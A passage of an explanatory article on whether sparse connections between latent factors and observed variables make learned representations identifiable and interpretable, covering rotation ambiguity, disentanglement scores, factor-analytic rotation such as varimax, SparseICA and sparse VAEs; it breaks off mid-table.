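# Whether sparse connections between latent factors and observations make learned representations more interpretable and disentangled

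## Latent factors, disentanglement and the problem of rotated solutions

Latent variable models explain many measured quantities in terms of a few hidden ones. Psychologists use them to account for scores on dozens of tests with a handful of abilities, biologists to trace the activity of thousands of genes to a smaller number of processes, and machine learning researchers to reduce an image or a text to a short list of numbers. Researchers call the hidden quantities factors, sources or latent variables, and "latent factor" here means any of these.

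A long-standing problem is that the factors in a fitted model may not be the ones that produced the data, because a model that mixes the true factors together can often fit equally well if its other parts are adjusted to compensate. One proposed remedy is to prefer models in which each measured quantity depends on only a few factors. This idea is old in statistics but fairly new in deep learning. How well it works may depend on whether the goal is to recover the true factors or to find factors that people can understand.

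### The model and its Jacobian

In the basic model, x = f(z), a mixing function f turns latent factors z into observed variables x. With film ratings, for example, x is the list of ratings that one viewer gives to a set of films, and z is the viewer's tastes for action, romance and so on. Real models also include noise, which changes little in what follows. The modeller sees only the ratings and has to estimate both z and f. A learned estimate of f is called a decoder, and it usually comes with an encoder, which maps ratings back to tastes.

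Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, use film ratings as a motivating example. A film belongs to only a few genres, so its rating should depend on only a few tastes. They likewise expect each word to relate to only a few topics, and each gene to only a few biological processes.

The Jacobian of f makes "depends on" precise. It is a table of partial derivatives with one row per observed variable and one column per latent factor, and each entry is the rate at which that variable responds to a small change in that factor. A small simulation by Moran and colleagues has two factors and seven observed variables:

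f(z) = (z₁, 2z₁, 3z₁², 4z₂, 5z₂, 6 sin z₂, 7z₁z₂)

The first row of the Jacobian is (1, 0), since the first variable changes one for one with z₁ and does not depend on z₂. The third row is (6z₁, 0) and the last is (7z₂, 7z₁). The footprint of a factor is the set of observed variables it affects, which are marked by the nonzero entries in its column. Here z₁ has the footprint {1, 2, 3, 7} and z₂ has {4, 5, 6, 7}.

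In a nonlinear model, the strength of a factor's effect on each observed variable changes from point to point, and the set of variables it affects, its footprint, can change too. For example, the horizontal position of a ball in a picture affects different pixels when the ball is on the left than when it is on the right. Some researchers therefore compute a footprint at each point, while others include a variable in the footprint if the factor affects it at any point.

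### Sparse dependence and sparse codes

The word "sparse" has two meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse. Sparse dependence is a property of f: each observed variable depends on few factors, so the Jacobian has many zeros. In an invented example with three genres it might look like this, with a cross for each nonzero entry:

| Film | Action | Romance | Comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
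| War film | × | | |
| Car-chase film | × | | |
| Period romance | | × | |
| Romantic comedy | | × | × |
| Buddy-cop comedy | × | | × |

A sparse code is a property of z. Few factors are active in any one example, whatever each of them affects. The rows of the table are now viewers, and the entries are how far each taste departs from the average:

| Viewer | Action | Romance | Comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
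| Ana | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Sparse connections don't imply that factors are rarely active, or vice versa. Every viewer could have some opinion of every genre, even if the ratings of each film depended on only one or two genres. Or a rare mood could make a few viewers give one star to everything they watch, in which case the factor would seldom be active but would be connected to every film.

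In linear models, sparse connections and sparse factor values are symmetric. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, write the data set as a matrix product X = AS, where A holds the effects of the factors and S holds their values in each example. Transposing gives Xᵀ = SᵀAᵀ, which swaps the roles of the two matrices. This symmetry may be one reason people conflate the two kinds of sparsity, but it has no obvious counterpart when f, the function that maps factors to observations, is a neural network.

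### Why a good fit does not settle the factors

Suppose that tastes for action and romance vary independently across viewers, each following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Plotted on two axes, the viewers form a round cloud. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors, (action − romance)/√2, which measures a preference for action over romance, and (action + romance)/√2, which measures a fondness for both. The cloud is still round, so the new factors are also independent and Gaussian. A decoder that rotates the axes back and then applies the original decoder f gives every viewer the same ratings as the original model, so more ratings will not help to choose between the two models.

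Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, show the same thing by formula. Let x = Uz, where U is a rotation of n standard Gaussian factors. The density of x is

p(x) = (2π)^(−n/2) · exp(−‖Uᵀx‖²/2) · |det Uᵀ| = (2π)^(−n/2) · exp(−‖x‖²/2)

because a rotation changes neither lengths nor volumes. U has dropped out, so the data contain no trace of it. Counting gives a rougher version of the argument: a Gaussian distribution with known means is fixed by its covariances, of which there are about n²/2, and the mixing matrix has n² unknown entries.

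Identifiability fails here. A model is identifiable if all versions that fit the data perfectly and meet the stated assumptions have the same latent factors, up to some named ambiguity. Formally, two parameter settings that give the same distribution of x must be equal. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate a failure with a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden Gaussian number with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is not negative. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can reveal μ and σ separately.

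The order of the factors is always arbitrary, and so is the scale of each one, since doubling a factor and halving its effects leaves the observations unchanged. In nonlinear models, any invertible transformation of a single factor is equally undetectable. Researchers therefore usually aim for element-wise recovery, in which each learned factor is an invertible function of exactly one true factor.

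If the data are a linear mixture of independent factors and at most one factor is Gaussian, independent component analysis (ICA) can find the original axes, because the factors' joint distribution is not rotationally symmetric. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than its parts are, so ICA searches for the directions in which the data look least Gaussian.

The way out closes again when f can be any smooth invertible function. The reason is a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s. Take two ratings x₁ and x₂ on a continuous scale, and replace x₂ by its percentile among the viewers who gave the first film the same rating x₁:

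g(x₁, x₂) = P(second rating < x₂, given that the first rating is x₁)

Within each such group the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 1, so knowing x₁ gives no information about the percentile g. The pair (x₁, g) is therefore a set of independent "factors" that determine both ratings exactly. But x₁ is just a film rating, and may well mix several tastes. The same method would produce an independent partner for any blend of the two ratings.

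Hyvärinen and Pajunen extended the construction to any number of variables in 1999. They proved that an unrestricted mixing function always allows infinitely many independent solutions, most of them mixtures of the true factors. The 2001 textbook therefore treats finding independent components and finding the original sources as separate problems. The two have the same answer in linear ICA, but in the nonlinear case independent components can always be found and may have little to do with the original sources.

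Later work restored identifiability by adding information about z, such as how it changes over time or a class label for each example. Other approaches restrict f instead, for example by assuming sparse dependence.

### The impossibility theorem of 2019 and the experiment behind it

Deep learning researchers took up the problem under the name "disentanglement". A representation is disentangled if each learned factor tracks exactly one true factor of variation. By 2018, several methods aimed to achieve this without labels. Nearly all were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together to reconstruct the data from a few noisy factors.

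Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no unsupervised method can learn disentangled representations in general. If z has two or more independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps T from the latent space to itself such that T(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of T(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere.

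The proof constructs T explicitly. T converts each factor to its percentile, converts the percentile to the matching value of a standard Gaussian, applies a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries, and then undoes the first two conversions.

If tastes are measured in percentiles, a viewer at the 90th percentile for action and the 50th for romance has Gaussian values of 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.91 and 0.91, which convert back to the 82nd percentile on both new factors. If the taste for action drops to the 60th percentile and romance stays at the 50th, both new factors fall to the 57th. Changing one true factor therefore changes both new factors, even though the new factors have the same distribution as the true ones.

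A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is therefore entangled with respect to T(z). A method that uses only x cannot determine whether z or T(z) generated the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this holds even with infinite data.

The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, but real data may have structure that favours z over T(z). Locatello and colleagues conclude that one needs assumptions about both the method and the data. The method has to prefer some solutions, and those solutions have to be the true ones for the data. With sparse dependence, a penalty on dense decoders supplies the preference, but the true mixing function also has to be sparse, and it may not be.

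The same paper reports an experiment that did much to reduce enthusiasm for the methods then in use. The team trained more than 12,000 models, covering six VAE variants with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds each, on seven image data sets with known factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

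Choosing a good model without labels was just as hard. The team picked the settings that scored best on one run and compared them with a randomly chosen model. On a new seed with the same data set and the same score, the picked settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% with a different data set, and to 54.9%, close to chance, when the score was also different. Representations with higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples.

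The experiment provides no evidence for or against sparse dependence, because none of the six methods penalised the number of pixels that a factor affects. They all regularised the learned factors themselves, mostly by pushing them towards independence.

### The argument for sparse dependence

The case for preferring sparse decoders has two steps, the first of which concerns recovering the true factors. Suppose that moving one learned factor shifts both the taste for action and the taste for romance. Every film that responds to either taste will then normally respond to the learned factor. In the seven-variable simulation, the true Jacobian has 8 nonzero entries. Rotating the two factors by 45 degrees makes each new factor affect all seven variables at almost every point, which raises the count to 14. Choosing the sparsest of all the models that fit might therefore recover the true factors.

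Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, start from this intuition, and they word it carefully: a mixed solution "may correspond to" a denser structure. The hedge is needed because effects can cancel. Say that a taste for action lifts three films by one point each, and a taste for big budgets lifts the same three and a fourth, also by one point. That makes seven nonzero effects. Now describe each viewer by the sum of the two tastes and by the taste for big budgets. With the sum held fixed, a greater taste for big budgets means an equally smaller taste for action, so the first three ratings stay where they were and only the fourth moves. The new description has four nonzero effects, gives identical ratings, and has a mixed factor in it. (If the original tastes were independent the new factors are correlated, so a model that insists on independence would rule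 this one out.)

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) show in *Mechanistic Independence* that the argument can hold despite some overlap. If each one-dimensional factor shares less than half of its footprint with the others, mixing raises the total count even when every shared effect cancels perfectly. For another theorem, they have to assume that a mixed factor's footprint is the union of its parts' footprints. They expect this to hold when f is nonlinear enough, but it can fail where the Jacobian is constant.

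The second step concerns interpretability, the degree to which a person can say what a learned factor stands for and predict what changing it will do. A factor connected to few observed variables may be easier to describe. Someone can read a list of twelve films and notice what they share, if they share anything visible, but can't realistically do this with four thousand. This is a conjecture about people, and theorems about recovery don't address it.

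The film example also shows that identifiability, disentanglement and interpretability are different properties. If an unrestricted model is trained twice on the same ratings, the first run might learn action and romance, and the second the rotated pair. The first run would be disentangled, but only by luck, because the model is not identifiable. The second would not be disentangled, yet its factors, "prefers action to romance" and "likes both", are about as easy to explain as the genres. And if a true factor were tolerance for a certain style of sound mixing, a model could recover it exactly without anyone who inspected it understanding what it represented.

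### Three scores for recovery

When researchers simulate the data or render the images themselves, they know the true factors and can measure how well a model has recovered them. Three scores for this are common in the literature.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) to work by Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to correlate every true factor with every learned factor, find the one-to-one matching with the largest total of absolute correlations, and average their absolute correlations over the matched pairs. A perfect score is 1.

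When the mean correlation coefficient uses ordinary (Pearson) correlation, it rewards recovery up to scale, so even harmless nonlinear stretching lowers the score. For example, a Gaussian factor recovered as its own cube correlates at only 0.77 with the original. Correlation among the true factors can inflate the score. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) works out a case in which each of two learned factors equals its true factor plus a fraction ε of the other true factor. If the true factors have correlation ρ, each learned factor correlates with its match at (1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ). For ε = 0.5, that is 0.89 when the true factors are independent and 0.98 when ρ = 0.8, although the amount of mixing is the same. Papers also use the same name for different procedures. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) matches each known concept to the learned feature that correlates with it best, so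 two concepts can share a feature.

Kim and Mnih introduced the FactorVAE score in *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018). To compute it, one fixes a single true factor at a random value and encodes a batch of examples in which everything else varies. The learned factor that varies least, relative to its usual variance, should be the one that tracks the fixed factor. Each batch gives one vote that pairs a learned factor with a true one. After 800 votes, a rule links each learned factor to the true factor it was paired with most often. The score is the accuracy of that rule, compared with 1/K for random guessing among K factors.

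Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed three measures, disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, known together as DCI. To compute them, one trains a model to predict each true factor from all the learned ones and records how important each learned factor is to each prediction. A learned factor scores 1 on disentanglement if all its importance goes to one true factor and 0 if it is spread evenly. The score is one minus the entropy of its importances, with the entropy scaled to run from 0 to 1. The overall disentanglement score is an average that gives more weight to the more important learned factors. Completeness measures whether each true factor is captured by a single learned one, and informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. In *DCI-ES* (2022), Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues formally linked the framework to identifiability.

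The three can disagree sharply. For two independent factors of equal variance and plenty of data, they work out as follows, taking the importances for DCI from the weights of a linear predictor:

| Learned factors | MCC | FactorVAE score | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true factors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each true factor plus half of the other | 0.89 | 1 | 0.08 |
| A 45-degree rotation | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 |

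The middle row has a perfect FactorVAE score because the matching learned factor still varies least when a true factor is held fixed, and the score does not depend on how much of the other factor leaks into it. DCI disentanglement drops almost to zero because recovering the true factors requires both learned factors, weighted two to one. Locatello and colleagues compute importances from boosted decision trees, which would give a different figure. The bottom row is useful for interpreting any reported MCC because, with two independent Gaussian factors, even the worst possible rotation scores 0.71.

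## Factor analysis and the search for sparse loadings

Psychologists encountered the rotation problem decades before deep learning researchers did, and they used sparsity to resolve it. Factor analysis uses a linear mixing function, x = Λz + noise, where x holds one person's test scores and z holds that person's abilities. The entry λⱼₖ of the matrix Λ is the loading of test j on factor k. In a linear model, Λ is the Jacobian, so sparse dependence means that Λ has many zeros.

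### Thurstone's simple structure

Thurstone (1934), in *The Vectors of Mind*, analysed nine tests that W. P. Alexander had given in Glasgow. Two factors accounted for most of the variance. When Thurstone plotted each test by its two loadings, the five verbal tests formed one cluster and the four performance tests another. He called the first cluster verbal ability and the second, tentatively, manipulation. He named the clusters rather than the axes because the correlations between tests stay the same wherever one draws the axes, so he regarded the individual factors as arbitrary and without fundamental psychological meaning.

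In books of 1935 and 1947, Thurstone proposed choosing the axes by rotating them until each test had as few nonzero loadings as possible, a result he called simple structure. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) reprints his five rules for recognising it. Each test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and each factor should have zero loadings on a good number of tests. For each pair of factors, several tests should load on one but not the other, only a few should load on both, and, if there are four or more factors in total, a large proportion should load on neither.

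In a plot of the tests' loadings on two such factors, most points lie along two streaks or near the origin. Thurstone would not interpret a solution until he had looked at these plots. He thought the five rules were "probably" sufficient to make a simple structure unique, but he had no proof. He complained that "so simple and plausible an idea should meet with a storm of protest" from statisticians.

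The statisticians' objection was reasonable. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin showed that all rotations fit equally well if the factors are Gaussian. Even if only one rotation gave simple loadings, that would not fully answer the objection, because that rotation is the true one only if the true loadings are simple.

### Kaiser's varimax

Thurstone rotated his axes by hand and judged the results by eye. Henry Kaiser, who wanted a formula that a computer could maximise, later dismissed the graphical method as scientific "nonsense", in a remark that a commentary from Psychometrika quotes. Kaiser (1958), in *The Varimax Criterion for Analytic Rotation in Factor Analysis*, proposed what became the standard method. With p tests, varimax chooses the rotation that maximises

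V = Σₖ [ (1/p) Σⱼ λⱼₖ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σⱼ λⱼₖ² )² ]

The bracketed term is the variance of the squared loadings in column k. It is large when a factor has some big loadings and many near zero, and zero when all the loadings have the same absolute value.

An earlier criterion, quartimax, in effect maximised the same variance along the rows. This simplifies the description of each test, but Kiers (2016), in slides on the paper's history, quotes Kaiser's objection that it "will often give a general factor". Quartimax allows every test to have its one large loading on the same factor, whereas maximising the variance down the columns discourages this.

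Kaiser also rescaled each row of loadings to length 1 before rotating, because loadings enter V to the fourth power. Without this step, a test with twice as much of its variance explained by the factors would have four times the influence on the rotation.

Kaiser's final goal was to find factors that stay the same when researchers add tests to a battery or remove them, rather than simplicity itself. He proved that varimax produces such factors when the tests form two pure clusters. Kiers points out that the proof does not extend to more than two factors and that any criterion based on column variances would also produce stable factors in the two-cluster case. According to the Psychometrika commentary, even minimising varimax would do so.

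### A rotation that sparsity gets right

Suppose that verbal and arithmetical ability are independent, each with variance 1, and that three noiseless tests measure them. The loadings are invented.

| Test | Verbal | Arithmetic | First rotated factor | Second rotated factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Sums | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Word problems | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

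The last two columns follow from a 45-degree rotation. The first rotated factor is (verbal + arithmetic)/√2 and the second is (arithmetic − verbal)/√2. Both sets of loadings give the covariance matrix

ΛΛᵀ = [1 0 1; 0 1 1; 1 1 2]

so if the factors are Gaussian, no amount of data can distinguish them. But the true loadings have four nonzero entries and the rotated ones have five. A test has a zero loading only if it lies exactly on one of the two axes, so every other angle gives six, apart from those that merely reorder the factors or flip their signs. Someone who looks for the sparsest rotation will therefore find the true abilities.

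Varimax also finds the true axes, but only with Kaiser's rescaling. On the unscaled loadings, V is 0.44 for the true axes and 0.56 for the rotated ones, because the word problems have twice the variance of the other tests and varimax therefore favours an axis closer to them. After rescaling, V is 0.33 for the true axes and 0.11 for the rotated ones.

The example also depends on the factors being uncorrelated. Many rotation methods allow correlated factors, including the one in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022), which looks for the sparsest loadings. In the example, the factors could then be verbal ability and the sum of the two abilities, which correlate at 0.71. Vocabulary would load only on verbal ability, word problems only on the sum, and the sums test on both, because it equals that sum minus verbal ability. This gives four nonzero loadings,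 the same number as the true factors. Adding a second vocabulary test and a second sums test would make the loadings on the true factors sparser than those on the alternative.

### A rotation that sparsity gets wrong

Now suppose that the true factors are speed and care, and that the three measures come from a timed quiz.

| Measure | Speed | Care | First rotated factor | Second rotated factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
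| Correct answers | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Questions attempted | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Bonus points | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | −0.71 |

All six true loadings are nonzero. The same 45-degree rotation leaves only four nonzero, and again the covariance matrix stays at [2 0 3; 0 2 1; 3 1 5]. The sparsest solution is now a pair of mixtures, (speed + care)/√2 and (care − speed)/√2. An analyst could easily call them competence and caution, and the names would fit the loadings well, since cautious people attempt fewer questions and earn fewer bonus points. Both factors are interpretable, but neither is one of the factors that produced the data.

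Varimax goes wrong in nearly the same way. With rescaling, it rotates the true axes by about 41 degrees and leaves loadings of 0.10 where the table has zeros. Most analysts would ignore loadings that small.

The failure does not depend on the convenient numbers in this example, where the first two rows are at right angles and one rotation can put both on an axis. With two factors, one can always rotate an axis onto some test and gain a zero, so if the true loadings have no zeros, the true axes can never be the sparsest. More generally, with k factors some rotation always produces at least k(k − 1)/2 zeros, so a true loading matrix with fewer zeros than that is never the sparsest. For ten factors and ten observed variables, at least 45 of the 100 true loadings must be zero for the method to be able to recover them.

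### When varimax recovers the true factors

Textbooks have long said that rotation is arbitrary but helps people interpret factors. Rohe and Zeng argue that it helps because varimax often estimates real factors. Anderson and Rubin's objection applies only to Gaussian factors, and varimax, like independent component analysis, can find the true axes of some non-Gaussian ones.

Their theorem covers varimax applied to the factor scores, which are each person's values on the factors, as estimated by principal component analysis. It assumes that people are independent draws from one population, that the factors are independent of one another with variance 1, and that each factor is leptokurtic, meaning that its kurtosis (the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance) is above the Gaussian value of 3. Under these conditions, the rotation that maximises the expected varimax criterion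 returns the true factors, up to order and sign. A further theorem shows that, under some limits on the tails, the estimates converge to the true factors as a noisy data matrix grows.

A short calculation shows why the kurtosis condition matters. When the scores have mean 0 and variance 1, maximising varimax amounts to maximising the total kurtosis of the columns. Take two independent factors with the same kurtosis κ and rotate them by an angle θ. Each new factor has kurtosis

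3 + (κ − 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The last bracket is 1 at the true axes and falls to ½ at 45 degrees, so the true axes give the maximum if κ is above 3. If the factors are Gaussian, κ − 3 is zero and every angle gives the same score. If κ is below 3, the maximum is at 45 degrees. For two uniformly distributed factors (κ = 1.8), varimax therefore gives the worst rotation, and more data makes this result more likely.

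Rohe and Zeng also prove that any non-constant variable that equals zero more than five sixths of the time is leptokurtic. For example, a factor that is 1 for a tenth of people and 0 for everyone else has a kurtosis of 8.1. They conclude that when Thurstone looked for streaks in his plots, he was checking for the non-Gaussian shape that makes the rotation identifiable, although he did not describe it in those terms.

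Applying this theorem to sparse dependence is complicated because zeros in the factor scores form a sparse code, whereas Thurstone's zeros were in the loadings. Linear models are symmetric, so the theorem also covers loadings, but only under the assumption that each test's loadings are independent random draws from leptokurtic distributions. This seems doubtful for tests that psychologists designed to measure one ability each, since a high loading on one factor would make a high loading on another less likely.

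Rohe and Zeng's main example is a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles by 102,660 words. They plot eight principal components against one another and find streaks at an angle to the axes. Varimax rotates the components so that the streaks line up with the axes. The streaks are good evidence that the factors are not Gaussian. But nobody knows the true factors behind newspaper articles, so the example can't show that varimax recovered them.

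Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, derive conditions under which varimax works or fails when the kurtosis is only just above 3 or the number of factors grows with the data. They leave the exact boundary between success and failure open.

With real data, rotation also rarely produces exact zeros. *Sparse estimation via nonconcave penalized likelihood in a factor analysis model* (2012) notes that even if every test truly loads on a single factor, sampling error will keep the fitted loadings from showing it. The paper therefore penalises nonzero loadings while fitting the model instead of rotating afterwards.

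### Recovering Gaussian factors from covariances

Varimax and independent component analysis both need non-Gaussian factors. In *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity*, Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead rely on zeros in the mixing matrix A and use only second-order statistics (the variances and covariances of the observed variables). Their model is x = As, with independent factors s of variance 1, as many observed variables as factors, and no noise. They look for the A with the fewest nonzero entries among all matrices that satisfy AAᵀ = Σ, the covariance matrix of x.

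The main condition for this to work is structural variability, which means that for any two factors, at least two observed variables must depend on exactly one of them. This resembles Thurstone's rule that, for each pair of factors, several tests should load on one and not on the other, but it requires only two variables instead of several.

To see where the number comes from, take two factors that both affect some variable, and rotate the pair until one of them no longer affects it. This removes one nonzero entry. Every variable that only one of the two factors used to affect now depends on both, which adds an entry for each. The net effect depends on how many such variables there are:

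- If there are none, the footprints are identical and the rotation makes the matrix sparser than the truth. The quiz example has this problem.
- If there is one, the counts tie. Let vocabulary have loadings (1, 0) and word problems (1, 1). A 45-degree rotation gives (0.71, −0.71) and (1.41, 0), which also has three nonzero entries and the same covariances.
- If there are two or more, the rotation adds more entries than it removes. In the first worked example the count goes from 4 to 4 − 1 + 2 = 5.

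Structural variability is therefore necessary. Without it, some loading matrix that mixes the factors is at least as sparse as the true one, so covariances and the number of zeros give no basis for choosing the true matrix over it.

This condition is not sufficient, because a rotation can involve more than two factors at once. Suppose three tests each depend on a different pair of three abilities. The footprints of any two abilities then differ in two tests, and the true loading matrix has six nonzero entries. But every 3 × 3 covariance matrix also has a triangular factorisation, with at most six nonzero entries, all on or below the diagonal. The true matrix can therefore at best tie for the fewest nonzero loadings, whatever their values are.

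Ng and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the rows and columns of the true matrix can be reordered to make it triangular, so that the first observed variable depends on one factor and each later one adds exactly one new factor. Later work calls a variable that depends on a single factor, as the first one does, an anchor feature.

They also assume faithfulness, meaning that any exact equation among the covariances follows from the positions of the zeros rather than from loadings that happen to cancel. This holds with probability 1 if the nonzero loadings are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Given all three assumptions, the sparsest triangular solution is the true mixing matrix, up to the order and signs of its columns.

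Two earlier results by Zheng and colleagues also covered linear mixtures of Gaussian factors, one of them allowing more observed variables than factors. Both required that no factor's footprint lie inside another's. This rules out models in which a general ability affects every test and narrower abilities affect some of them. Intelligence researchers have taken such models seriously since Charles Spearman introduced his general factor. Structural variability allows them. For example, if a general ability affects three tests, and the second and third tests each involve a narrower ability of its own, the footprints are {1, 2, 3}, {2} and {3}, and every pair of footprints differs in two tests.

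Ng and colleagues prove that structural variability is strictly weaker than either of the earlier footprint conditions. Their theorem as a whole is harder to rank, since it adds the triangular assumption. The matrix in which each test depends on a different pair of abilities meets one of the earlier conditions, structural sparsity, which requires that for each factor there be a set of observed variables whose only shared factor is that one. It fails the triangular assumption. The earlier result for linear mixtures does not settle that case either, because it needs a further technical assumption, and the tie shows that this assumption must fail there. (Structural sparsity reappears in a theorem about nonlinear mixtures.)

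This work is also closely linked to causal discovery, which tries to infer which variables influence which. Ng and colleagues show that a matrix satisfies structural variability and the triangular assumption exactly when a corresponding causal graph without cycles is the only one that implies its set of conditional independences. The tie between vocabulary and word problems corresponds to the fact that a correlation between two variables does not reveal which causes the other.

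### The estimation method and its tests

Counting nonzero entries exactly would mean searching over an enormous number of zero patterns. The method of Ng and colleagues, SparseICA, replaces the count with a smooth penalty on each entry a of the matrix:

- λ|a| − a²/(2α) if |a| ≤ αλ
- αλ²/2 if |a| is larger

The penalty pushes small entries towards zero but levels off for large ones, so it does not keep shrinking them as a plain sum of absolute values would. One version of SparseICA minimises this penalty while requiring AAᵀ to match the sample covariance matrix, and another adds it to the negative Gaussian log-likelihood.

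Both versions must also keep the matrix triangular up to reordering, so they treat the off-diagonal entries as arrows in a graph and require the summed weights of all closed loops to equal zero. The optimisation can get stuck in poor local solutions, so the team runs it from 30 random starting points and selects the best result. They then set entries below 0.01 to zero.

They simulated ten factors and ten observed variables, drew the nonzero loadings uniformly from −0.8 to −0.2 and from 0.2 to 0.8, and repeated each setting ten times. They scored the results by mean correlation coefficient and by a measure of error in the mixing matrix. When all ten factors were Gaussian, SparseICA on data that met the assumptions did better at every sample size than two comparison methods on data that violated both structural variability and the triangular assumption. The comparison methods were a version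 of SparseICA without the triangular constraint and FastICA, a standard method that depends on non-Gaussian factors. The differences were significant at the 5% level. FastICA did no better on the data that met the assumptions, so those data were not simply easier.

In a second set of runs, with 1,000 samples, the share of Gaussian factors ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points, and the other factors had exponential distributions. SparseICA's scores stayed about the same throughout, while FastICA's fell as that share rose.

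These results support the theorem as a whole but provide little evidence about its individual assumptions, because the comparison data violated structural variability and the triangular assumption at the same time. Every data set was synthetic, and the paper lists real applications and finite-sample analysis as future work.

The assumption of no noise is a further obstacle for psychologists, because in factor analysis each test has its own noise variance. The covariance matrix is therefore ΛΛᵀ plus an unknown diagonal matrix, and psychologists have to separate the two before they can compare the sparsity of different rotations. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2025) reports that the best-known condition guaranteeing a unique separation is still one from 1956, by Anderson and Rubin. It offers a new criterion that can be checked on the graph of which factors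 affect which variables.

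## Sparse decoders for text, film ratings and gene activity

The results on sparse loadings assume that each observed variable is a weighted sum of the factors. Moran and colleagues extended sparse loadings to neural networks with the sparse VAE, a variational autoencoder for data in which each observed variable, such as a word, film or gene, has the same meaning in every sample. They proved that the factors are identifiable if some observed variables depend on only one factor, and tested the method on simulated data and three real data sets.

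### A mask for each observed variable

In an ordinary VAE, all K factors enter the decoder together and every output can depend on all of them. The sparse VAE gives each observed variable j its own list of K weights and multiplies the factors by these weights before they enter the network. For example i,

xᵢⱼ = fⱼ(wⱼ₁zᵢ₁, …, wⱼₖzᵢₖ) + noise

where k in this formula runs up to K. If the weight for a factor is zero, that factor cannot affect variable j in any example. The weights form a matrix W with one row per observed variable and one column per factor, much like the loading matrix in factor analysis. A factor's footprint therefore lies within the nonzero entries of its column, however complicated the network is.

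To make most weights zero, the model uses a prior called the spike-and-slab lasso. It treats each weight as a draw from one of two distributions centred on zero, a narrow "spike" or a wide "slab". Both have the density (λ/2)·exp(−λ|w|), with a large λ₀ for the spike and a small λ₁ for the slab. In training, this amounts to a penalty on |w| whose strength depends on the probability p that the weight came from the slab:

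strength = λ₁p + λ₀(1 − p)

The settings for the film data are λ₀ = 10 and λ₁ = 1. If half of all weights come from the slab, a weight of 0 has p = 1/11 and a penalty strength of 9.2, while a weight of 1 has p above 0.99 and a strength of about 1. Like the SparseICA penalty, the prior pushes small weights strongly towards zero and has little effect on large ones.

Each factor also has its own share of slab weights, so a popular genre can affect more films than an obscure one. Because the prior can empty a whole column, the modeller can start with too many factors and let training remove the surplus.

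Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm first computes p for every weight from its current size and uses these probabilities to update each factor's share. It then takes a gradient step on the encoder, the decoder and W together. The second step takes a lot of computation because each observed variable needs its own masked copy of the factors, and so its own pass through the decoder. With a vocabulary of 500 words, the sparse VAE needs 500 passes, compared with one for an ordinary VAE.

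### Known anchor features give element-wise recovery

A different set of factors with a different mask might fit just as well, so the mask alone does not make the factors identifiable. The proof of identifiability relies on anchor features, which are observed variables that depend on only one factor. Every factor must have at least two anchor features whose expected values are the same function of that factor. The factors may be correlated, which independent component analysis does not allow.

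Suppose first that someone has told us which variables are the anchors. If variable j is an anchor for factor k, its expected value depends on zₖ and nothing else. Take two models that fit the data perfectly, and mark their factors and response functions with a tilde and a hat. They must agree on the anchor's expected value, so

f̃ⱼ(z̃ₖ) = f̂ⱼ(ẑₖ), and therefore z̃ₖ = f̃ⱼ⁻¹(f̂ⱼ(ẑₖ))

if the response is invertible. The right-hand side contains only one of the second model's factors. As every factor has an anchor, this gives element-wise recovery, whatever the other observed variables look like.

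The 2021 theorem does not require an invertible response. Without that requirement, its assumptions seem too weak, because an anchor that responds to z² reveals the size of z but not its sign.

### Finding the anchors from covariances

In practice, nobody knows the anchors in advance. To show that they can be identified from the data, Moran and colleagues adapt a result for linear models from *Adaptive Estimation in Structured Factor Models with Applications to Overlapping Clustering* (Bing, Bunea and colleagues, 2017). Two anchors for the same factor covary more strongly with each other than either does with a variable that mixes several factors.

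Consider an invented set of news articles in which the amounts of sport and politics each have variance 1, with a covariance of 0.6. "Goalkeeper" and "midfielder" depend only on sport, "senator" and "ballot" depend only on politics, and "campaign" gives a weight of one half to each. The covariances between different words are:

| | Goalkeeper | Midfielder | Senator | Ballot | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
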